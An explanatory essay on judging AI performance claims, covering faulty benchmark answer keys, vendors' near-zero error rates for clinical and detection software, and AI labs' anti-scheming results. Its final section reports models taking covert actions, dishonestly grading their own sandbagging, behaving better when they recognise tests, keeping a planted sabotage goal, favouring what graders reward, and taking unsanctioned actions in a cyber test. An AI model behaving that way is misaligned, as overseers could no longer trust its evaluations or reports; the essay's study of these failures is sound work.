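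The grading procedure revealed more about the answers. GPT-4 graded each answer by comparing it with the official solution, and the program tried another kind of prompt whenever the grade was too low, stopping when an answer passed. In a real exam, no one tells students which answers to redo. On a multiple-choice question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, and this procedure would then count the question as solved.

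Repeated attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it has an independent 5% chance of accepting each bad answer, it has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 20 bad answers to the same question. It can therefore mark even an unanswerable question as solved.

The students also started to re-run the simplest version of the experiment, in which GPT-4 had no solved examples. Of the first 96 questions they graded, about 58% of the answers were correct and 32% were wrong. The rest were invalid or mostly correct. Even if all of those counted as correct, the score would be 68%, more than four standard errors below the reported 90%. The students warned that their grading was unfinished, and the first 96 questions may not be typical, but either is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Checking the reported score against the 96.5% ceiling could not have exposed this error,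 because 90% is below the ceiling.

Nine days after the paper appeared, its senior author, Iddo Drori, withdrew it. Three co-authors, all MIT professors, said Drori had posted it without the consent of many co-authors and despite warnings about problems. iSchools' *News Feature* (2023), which summarises a report in the Chronicle of Higher Education, adds that MIT instructors had not given permission to use their course materials.

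### What wrong answer keys do to the highest score

On a multiple-choice test, mistakes in the answer key usually limit the maximum score. If a fraction e of the answers in the key are wrong, a solver who always gives the right answer scores about 1 − e. A higher score suggests that the model learned the key instead of solving the questions, as some models did with coding benchmarks whose answers had leaked.

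MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has many such mistakes. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a question whose key lists destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor (an influence from living things). The right answer is clearly another option, a sudden loss of animals for food. Some mistakes are copying errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which introduced a corrected version called MMLU-Redux, describes cases where the original source gives the answer as B but MMLU has C.

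Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder looked for errors in MMLU's answer key in a preprint dated 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 MMLU questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

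The 63 wrong keys are about 1.2% of the questions, but this is a lower bound because Yue and Vance examined a key only when all 12 models' answers differed from it. This method caught only 34 (40%) of the 85 wrong keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected in the same set. If it caught 40% of all wrong keys, the total would be 63/0.4, or about 158.

| Wrong keys counted | Number | Share of questions | Score of a perfect solver |
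|---|---|---|---|
| Those that all 12 models opposed | 63 | 1.2% | 98.8% |
| Those, plus the other 51 that MMLU-Redux had corrected | 114 | 2.1% | 97.9% |
| Estimated total | about 158 | 2.9% | 97.1% |

The estimate is rough because 85 known errors are a small sample, and chance alone allows a total from about 125 to 215. The total would be higher if the models and the reviewers tended to notice the same obvious mistakes. But using too low a count of wrong keys is cautious, because it sets the ceiling too high. A score of 99% on these questions would be suspect even on the lowest count.

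Agreement among models is less reliable evidence of a wrong answer key in other subjects. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 models on medical questions, and all 12 missed the same 107. On 94 of those, at least eight models chose the same answer. A separate model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked the keys without seeing the other models' answers, and it still rated 59 of the 94 questions faulty after a second check. On the other 35, the models may have shared a mistake. Claude is also a language model and may share their misconceptions, so the researchers released its verdicts for doctors to review.

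Of all the questions it checked, the auditor's final list included 125 with wrong, outdated, ambiguous or equally defensible answers. Removing them raised every model's score by two to three points but barely changed the ranking. Faulty answer keys can therefore matter a lot for judging whether a score is possible, even when they have little effect on which model comes out best.

### When a score above the ceiling is honest

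A solver can match a wrong key without having seen it. If m is the chance of doing so, the highest average score becomes

1 − e + e × m

The chance m that a perfect solver matches a wrong key is zero when another option is clearly right, because the solver always picks that option. It is 1/4 when none of the four options is right and the solver has to guess. If 3% of keys are wrong and the solver has to guess on all of those questions, the ceiling on its expected score rises from 97% to 97.75%.

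Luck can raise a score slightly above this maximum. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 30 of which have wrong answers in the key, and a model scores 98.5%. Even if it answered the other 970 correctly, it must have matched at least 15 of the wrong answers. Guessing among four options would produce that many matches only about 0.3% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. A score of 97.5% would require only five matches, and guessing would usually produce at least that many.

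Shared mistakes are a more serious problem, because m can then be much higher than 1/4. A model that learned from the same outdated textbook as the person who wrote the key will give the same outdated answer, even if it has never seen the test. It gains points by repeating the key's errors, whereas the ceiling applies to a solver who is always right.

Auditors of a test can also be mistaken about which questions are faulty. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* describes a question on what a self-referential book by someone called Kramer might be about, with four objects as options. The answer is a coffee table, which looks arbitrary unless you know that Kramer, a character in the television comedy Seinfeld, wrote a coffee-table book about coffee tables. A model that knows the episode can answer honestly, so counting the question as unanswerable would set the maximum possible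 score too low.

The ceiling also depends on the grading and the version of the test. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong describes a grader that rejects "4.00" when the answer key has "4", which lowers the highest possible score for some models but not others. A developer who used MMLU-Redux's corrected answer key could honestly score above the ceiling of the original MMLU, so a reader should find out which version the developer used before suspecting leakage.

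A model's individual answers, if available, are better evidence than its total score of whether it has seen the exam. It probably has if it often gives the keyed answer where the key is wrong, and does so much more often than equally capable models. All 12 models in Yue and Vance's study rejected the 63 wrong keys, so they evidently hadn't just repeated a memorised list. But Yue and Vance found those errors because every model had rejected the key, so the 51 other known errors are a fairer check for memorised answers. Outsiders can run this check because Yue and Vance published their comparison data.

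## Vendors' claims of near-zero error

A reader can check a vendor's claim of near-zero error by looking at whether the vendor examined enough cases to support it. A ceiling on possible scores doesn't help, because a product could in principle make no mistakes.

### One severe error in 100,000 summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for staff. Such software sometimes hallucinates, stating things the patient's records don't support. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company their patients' data in real time. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, after a state investigation found that its figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The announcement does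 not give the true rate.

Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Healthcare Dive reported Pieces as saying that it had signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, not a financial settlement. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG*, Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its hallucination rate, so the settlement left the dispute about that rate unresolved. Pieces also objected that the agreement mentioned no safety concerns and that the industry has no common scale for the severity of hallucinations.

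The company's own earlier figure was a reason for caution. In August 2023 Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate below 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. The announcement also wrote this rate as "<.001". The later advertising included a rate of less than 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred times lower. Adding a percent sign to the old figure would produce the new one. The software may have improved, as the chief executive said it was doing, but a customer could have asked for the counts behind both figures.

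### The rule of three

Suppose that a product makes a severe error in a share p of its summaries, and reviewers check n summaries chosen at random. The chance that they find no severe error is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

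p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, because some surgeons were claiming no deaths or complications in their keyhole operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and advise using it for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 100 operations and no complications can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

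To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none. Some statisticians use a stricter bound of 3.7/n, described by the University of York, which lowers that chance to 2.5%. It would require about 370,000 summaries.

Published reviews are far smaller. Stanford (2026) reported no severe harm in feedback on 100 AI-written discharge summaries, which is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of one severe error in 33 summaries. The report includes 110 physician ratings (88 for no potential harm, 21 for mild and 1 for moderate), so some summaries presumably had more than one rating.

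Large reviews are rare partly because they take so much time. In a study by UMass Amherst and the company Mendel, a trained clinician needed 92 minutes on average to label one AI-written summary, according to Clinical Trials Arena. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 250 people working full-time for a year. Someone looking only for severe errors could work much faster, but even at five minutes per summary, the review would take 25,000 hours.

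Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That was enough for a review of 300,000, which would have covered about one in 18. At exactly the advertised rate, the 5.4 million summaries would contain 54 severe errors.

### When reviewers find a few errors, or miss some

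Finding an error doesn't refute a claimed rate, but it raises the number of checks needed to support it. The same reasoning applies, with the chance of finding no errors replaced by the chance of finding no more than the observed number:

| Severe errors found | 95% upper bound on the rate | Summaries needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
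| 3 | 7.8/n | 780,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |

Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* also gives a bound of 4.7/n after one event, although Cook uses a different, Bayesian method.

Reviewers miss errors too. If they notice only a share s of the severe ones, the bound after a clean review is 3/(n × s), so reviewers who notice half of them need to check 600,000 summaries to reach the same bound. In the study of 92-minute reviews, Mendel's automated checker found hallucinations that human experts had missed, though it also overestimated the total. A vendor can measure s by planting known errors in some summaries and counting how many the reviewers catch.

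Counting complaints gives much weaker evidence than reviewing the summaries. If busy hospital staff reported one in 20 severe errors, a vendor would need 6 million summaries without a complaint to support a severe error rate of 1 in 100,000. That is more summaries than Pieces had ever produced.

The rule also assumes that errors occur independently. The first million Pieces summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If a summary repeats a mistake from the previous day's, a patient's 14 summaries count as closer to one independent check than to 14. In the extreme case, finding no severe errors in all million summaries would show only that fewer than 1 patient in 24,000 had one in their summaries.

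Refuting a claim of this kind takes much less data than supporting it. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a hospital that reviews 1,000 summaries has only a 1% chance of finding a severe error. Finding one would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the claim, but finding none would be weak support for it, since a product with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass the same review nine times out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to an AI laboratory that reports no bad behaviour in a fixed number of its own safety tests.

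### An error rate per what?

An error rate also depends on the definition of an error and the unit in the denominator. TORTUS, which sells AI note-taking software to doctors, describes a study in which clinicians checked 450 AI-written notes. They found 191 hallucinated sentences and considered 84 of them major. The notes contained 12,999 sentences, so 0.65% of sentences had a major hallucination. If no note had more than one, 19% of notes (84 of 450) had a major hallucination.

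Pieces's advertised rate is about 650 times lower than the first figure and almost 19,000 times lower than the second. The comparison is rough because the 450 notes came from 18 experimental set-ups rather than a finished product, and "major" may cover much more than "severe". Pieces also said that people supervised its system, so its rate may describe summaries that someone had already corrected. But with a gap this large, the claim depends heavily on what the company counted as severe, and even careful readers disagree about severity. In the Stanford review, one physician thought a summary was likely to cause moderate harm because it left out a completed course of antibiotics, but independent reviewers decided that it posed no risk.

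### A text detector with 98% accuracy, or 74%, or 53%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a detector that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It advertised the detector as 98.3% accurate. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint about this claim, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built, trained or tested the underlying model. Two students in Norway had made it for their undergraduate thesis and released it free of charge.

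The students' measurement seems to have been sound for the text they had in mind. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje trained this version on 20,000 research abstracts and reported 98.2% accuracy on text of the same kind. They also trained a version on Wikipedia introductions, with 99.8% accuracy on those, and a third on a mixture. Workado sold the academic version mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing. The students' best result for that version on non-academic text was 74.5% accuracy.

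When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it gave the accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model recognised, which is its sensitivity. Accuracy also includes the human texts it classified correctly. If the students' test was half human and half AI-written, and both figures come from the same test, the formula used earlier for medical software gives the share of human texts that it classified correctly:

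2 × 74.5% − 53.2% = 95.8%

On those assumptions, the detector misses nearly half of AI-written texts but wrongly flags only about 4% of human ones. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is fair for the detector's chance of catching an AI-written text, but a coin toss would also flag half of all human texts.

The same detector can have almost any accuracy between 53% and 96%, depending on the mixture of texts. So can its usefulness to a teacher or editor who has to act on a flag:

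| Share of texts written by AI | Accuracy, from the non-academic figures | Flagged texts that are human, from the same figures | Flagged texts that are human, if the detector were right 98.3% of the time on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 89% | 63% |
| 5% | 94% | 60% | 25% |
| 20% | 87% | 24% | 6% |
| 50% | 75% | 7% | 2% |
| 90% | 57% | 1% | 0.2% |

Suppose an editor receives 1,000 articles, of which 50 are AI-written. The detector catches about 27 of the 50 and wrongly flags about 40 of the 950 human ones. This means 40 of the 67 flagged articles, or 60%, were written by people. The detector's accuracy is still almost 94%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 95%.

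The last column shows that even if the 98.3% figure were true, a flag would not prove that a particular article was written by AI. If AI wrote 5% of articles, a quarter of the accused writers would be innocent. The share of flags that are correct is the detector's positive predictive value, and a vendor cannot calculate it without knowing what share of the text its customers receive is written by AI.

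### Epic's sepsis model, old and new

Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use, released a model in 2018 to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't change merely because sepsis is more or less common.

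University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, Jercich wrote in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Epic and the University of Michigan team had measured different things. In the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The first version of Epic's model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a model can score well by reflecting that suspicion, which is close to leakage.

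Michigan's AUC of 0.63 was one of many results for Epic's sepsis model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A study of nine hospitals, summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

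Those figures describe a model that Epic has since replaced, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Epic released version 2 in 2022, and each hospital can tune it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Two Epic employees had told them in an online meeting that its AUC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. The outside test found an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, which ran silently on the same patients.

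The vendor's figure held up this time, but many of the alerts were still wrong. Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold at each site to catch 60% of the sepsis cases:

| Health system | AUC of version 2 | Visits with sepsis | Visits with an alert that had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
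| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than of Oregon's, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and everything else had stayed the same, about half of its alerts would have been correct.

The 60% also leaves out some patients. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients were 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the threshold caught about 42% of the total. The AUC depends on the prediction window. When each score was judged on whether it predicted sepsis within four hours, the model's AUC was 0.75 to 0.86.

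Two facts weaken the match between 0.83–0.86 and 0.82–0.92 as independent confirmation. All four health systems had tuned the model on their own past patients before the test. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also reports that Epic trained version 2 on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the same definition, so the 2021 disagreement between Epic and its critics could not arise.

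Their paper also contains a small inconsistency. The text gives 7,401 visits with sepsis and 221,695 without, which add up to 229,096 instead of the stated total of 227,091. The four sites' own counts add up to 219,690 visits without sepsis. Adding the 7,401 visits with sepsis gives the stated total, so 221,695 is almost certainly a misprint.

### How far do vendors' figures fall?

| Product | Vendor's figure | Result under other conditions or in outside tests |
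|---|---|---|
| Pieces summaries | Under 1 severe hallucination in 100,000 | The Texas Attorney General called it likely inaccurate but gave no other rate |
| Workado detector | 98.3% accurate | 74.5% at best on non-academic text |
| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | AUC 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan; 0.47 to 0.84 elsewhere |
| Epic sepsis model, version 2 | AUC 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 |

Subtracting the score expected from guessing makes the drops easier to compare. Version 1's advantage over guessing was 0.26 to 0.33 according to Epic but 0.13 at Michigan, a loss of at least half. Workado's detector also lost about half its advantage, dropping from 48 points above guessing to 24 or 25. Version 2 lost almost none of its advantage, even at the worst site.

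Half is a poor general rule, though, because Workado and version 1, like Reflection and IQuest-Coder, became well known because their figures failed when checked. A hospital that applied version 1's drop in AUC to version 2 would have wrongly expected an AUC of 0.63 to 0.73, when the lowest outside result was 0.82.

A more useful question is how the vendor's test differs from the customer's use. Workado tested on academic abstracts while its customers submitted marketing copy, which anyone could have discovered from the students' public page. Version 1's developer and critics disagreed about which patients had sepsis. When the test closely matches the use, as with version 2 after local tuning, there is less reason to expect a large drop in performance. Wong and colleagues still recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, because even the tuned version's performance varied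 so much between sites.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's complaint alleged that Workado's 98% accuracy claim was false or misleading, or that the company lacked evidence for it at the time, so the FTC did not have to prove the figure false. The commission approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*, and the FTC gives the vote as 3–0. Workado may no longer claim that an AI-detection product works unless it already has competent and reliable evidence. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement and send the commission compliance reports.

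The version of the order that the FTC released for public comment gave more detail about the required evidence, which must be sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness (FTC, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI*, 2025). Workado must also describe this evidence on its website no later than a day after making a claim. The rules, most of which last 20 years, cover detectors for images and video as well as text.

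The Texas settlement requires Pieces to describe its accuracy truthfully, whereas the FTC order requires the evidence before a claim can be advertised. For near-zero error rates, the required quantity of evidence is the hardest part to meet. A vendor that reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen summaries and found no severe error could advertise a rate below 0.3%. To advertise 0.001%, it would need to review 300,000, also with no severe error.

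## Laboratories' reports that training removed bad behaviour

Reviewers can estimate the error rate of hospital software from a random sample of its summaries, because the software writes the same summary whether or not anyone will check it. AI developers publish similarly low rates for bad behaviour in their models, such as lying about finished work or secretly breaking rules. Those rates are harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. In that case, the rule of three would limit the rate only for situations that look like tests to the model.

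### Training o3 not to scheme

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that a form of training had cut secretive behaviour about thirtyfold. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to share the developer's aims while secretly pursuing something else. Nobody can observe a secret aim directly, so the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

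They started from o3 and o4-mini, two OpenAI models that customers were already using. Both write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo pointed out in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, that these models had already been through a lot of alignment training.

The new training used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to read and reason about a set of rules before it acts. The rules forbid covert actions and strategic deception. They also require the model to report violations, treat doubtful cases as violations, and, if it cannot comply, refuse the task and alert someone. According to Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), the training covered only a narrow set of situations, in which the model had an incentive to break a rule secretly.

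The tests were much broader, with 26 evaluations and more than 180 scenarios, including software projects, office work and strategic games. The researchers put models in situations where secrecy would help them reach a goal, but never told them to be secretive. In one scenario, o3 had to grade a record of itself deliberately doing badly on another test, after learning that being caught would stop its release. In some runs it graded the record honestly only because it correctly guessed that the situation was a test.

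| Share of responses | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions before training | 13% | 8.7% |
| Covert actions after training | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, before training | 2.3% | 0.9% |
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, after training | 4.5% | 5.5% |

Different researchers built the test and training scenarios, using different methods, so the models are unlikely to have simply memorised the right responses. But Apollo both led the evaluations and built training scenarios, and the two organisations shared their data, so the evaluations were not an independent re-test.

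Training produced a much smaller improvement on another test, OpenAI's internal collection of conversations that resemble ordinary use of ChatGPT. The collection includes cases where a model might say that it fixed a user's program when it didn't. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, whereas a thirtyfold reduction would have left about 1%. OpenAI warns that the two results are not directly comparable because it measured them differently, and it admits that it does not fully understand why the reduction was not larger. The smaller improvement is probably the better guide to how the training would affect everyday use.

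Apollo also tested how durable the training was. When o4-mini received further training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, so the reduction shrank from 29-fold to 11-fold. The model also began to treat the rules as a little more optional. In another experiment, the researchers first trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, but when the researchers probed further, they still found cases where the model broke the rules to pursue it.

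### Did the models recognise the tests?

OpenAI and Apollo themselves raised the main alternative explanation. If a model misbehaves less when it thinks someone is testing it, and training makes it suspect tests more often, its score will improve even if its behaviour outside tests stays the same.

The researchers checked the first part of this explanation by editing o3's chain of thought. Covert actions became more common when they removed reasoning about being tested and less common when they inserted it. This is better evidence than a correlation because they changed only the reasoning and kept the scenario the same. The table shows the second part, as both models mentioned tests more often after training. Apollo concluded that recognising tests could explain part of the improvement, but neither organisation's summary gives a figure for how much.

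Suppose that every response in which the trained o3 mentioned a test would otherwise have contained a covert action. Based on the published rates, o3's covert action rate would then have been 4.9% (0.4% + 4.5%), still far below the 13% before training. The same assumption gives 5.8% for o4-mini, compared with 8.7% before training. Recognition that appears in the written reasoning can therefore explain at most about a third of o3's improvement and two thirds of o4-mini's. The true shares are probably much smaller, because most responses contained no covert action even before training.

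That limit does not cover a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Apollo also found the chains of thought hard to interpret, because they can run to many pages without a clear conclusion and sometimes use words in unusual ways. More of the improvement could therefore come from models recognising tests without saying so, and these experiments cannot show how much.

Recognition of tests also increases without safety training. Apollo compared an early and a late version of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve its capabilities. The share of responses that mentioned being tested rose from 2.0% to 20.6%. A developer's models could therefore improve on tests for scheming even if the developer had done nothing to make them more honest.

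### What does the model think its grader rewards?

In 2026 researchers from Apollo and OpenAI developed a way to measure this kind of problem that doesn't depend on what a model writes in its reasoning (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). They studied whether a model does what it believes its grader will reward, even when its user or developer wants something else. The grader is whatever scores the model's answers, usually another program. In one example, the researchers asked a model for a random odd number while a stray block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

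To measure this tendency, they made two copies of the same model and trained them on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. One set of documents implied that the grader rewarded a certain style of programming and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then calculated

grader gap = share of answers in the style when the grader wants it − share when the grader wants the opposite

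If the first copy uses the style in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap. Using two opposed authorities matters because a single set of documents might make a style more common just by mentioning it often.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they already knew. One open model had a gap of 33 points on average, and a version trained to cheat its grader had a gap of 86.

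They then applied the method to several stages of an o3 training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as the run continued, while the model's preference between the other authorities stayed near zero. The grader's influence on the model's honesty also grew. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. Whether the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finished work strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise, but made little difference to the early version.

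This makes it more plausible that a low rate of covert actions partly reflects a model's beliefs about what the test rewards. It doesn't show that this was the only reason the trained o3 of 2025 was honest, because Højmark and colleagues tested versions without anti-scheming training. The invented documents may also have given the models firmer beliefs about their grader than they would normally have.

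The same difficulty later arose with another company's models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Internet access was on and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The institute investigated and found that newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone therefore cannot show whether the newer models behave better or only recognise tests more often.

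### How much improvement to expect anyway

A safety score might rise without any safety work because the model recognises the test. It might also rise because the model's general ability has improved, since many safety tests partly measure knowledge or reasoning. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety scores and general ability are correlated. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

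The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, such as MMLU and tests of school mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum became each model's capability score, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

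Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
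|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
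| Calibration error on MMLU | Being right as often as its stated confidence implies | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first five safety benchmarks track capability at least as closely as the ordinary ones track each other. But more capable models were more sycophantic. Small differences in a benchmark's design can also change its correlation with capability. BBQ, a test of social bias, has some ambiguous questions and some that contain enough information to answer. Scores on the ambiguous questions had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, while scores on the answerable ones had a correlation of 76.8%. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting results on the answerable questions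 as evidence of safety.

A reader can use these correlations to estimate how much of a gain to expect from capability alone. With both changes measured in standard deviations,

expected change in safety score = correlation × change in capability

Suppose that a new model is one standard deviation more capable than its predecessor, and that scores on each safety benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points. TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.812 with capability, so the new model should score about 8 points higher on it without any extra safety work. If the developer reports a gain of 12 points, capability doesn't account for 4 of them. But the scores of equally capable models have a standard deviation of about 10 × √(1 − 0.812²), or 5.8 points, so an extra 4 points is not unusual.

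On the sycophancy test, the same calculation predicts a fall of about 7 points. A model that kept its predecessor's score would have done about 7 points better than expected, and a reader who looked only for rising scores would miss that improvement. The formula is approximate because Ren and colleagues correlated rankings rather than scores.

A reader could subtract too much, because developers of more capable chat models may also put more work into safety, which would account for part of the correlation. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The correlation for TruthfulQA was still 69.7%, so safety training is unlikely to explain most of it. The study covers models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 70B, so a reader would have to recalculate the correlations before applying them to current models.

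General capability is a poor explanation for the o3 result, because the researchers compared the same model before and after a short extra stage of training. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models also scored worse on the two tests of how models tend to behave rather than what they know.

A model would be expected to recognise more tests even without safety training, and the effect of this on covert actions can be estimated. Suppose that a model never takes covert actions when it mentions a test, and that it mentions tests in 2.0% of responses at first and 20.6% later, as in the run without safety training. Covert actions that started at 13% would then fall to about 10.5%. A fall to 0.4% is far larger, so either the training changed the model's behaviour in these scenarios or the model recognised most of the tests without mentioning them.

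### Agreeing with a conclusion but not the evidence

Developers also make claims about whether their models are safe overall. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026 and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

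Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this estimate with a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic bases the second claim on its experience with earlier models and with training designed to produce bad behaviour, on how it trained the current models, and on the results of its alignment tests.

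The reason based on earlier models is a base-rate argument, with Anthropic's own models as the reference class. Its weakness is that an earlier model counts as free of hidden misalignment if nobody found any. If the tests could not detect hidden misalignment, the record would look equally clean whether or not the models had it. The four reasons may share this weakness, in which case they give less support than four independent reasons would. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could cause this weakness.

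METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

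These positions are compatible. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be badly misaligned and also able to get past every safeguard. If the chance that it can get past them is only 1%, the risk is at most 1%, even if the evidence about its aims is worthless. If a later model has a 50% chance, the limit rises to 50%, and the same evidence is no longer good enough. An argument from limited capabilities therefore has to be made again for each new model.

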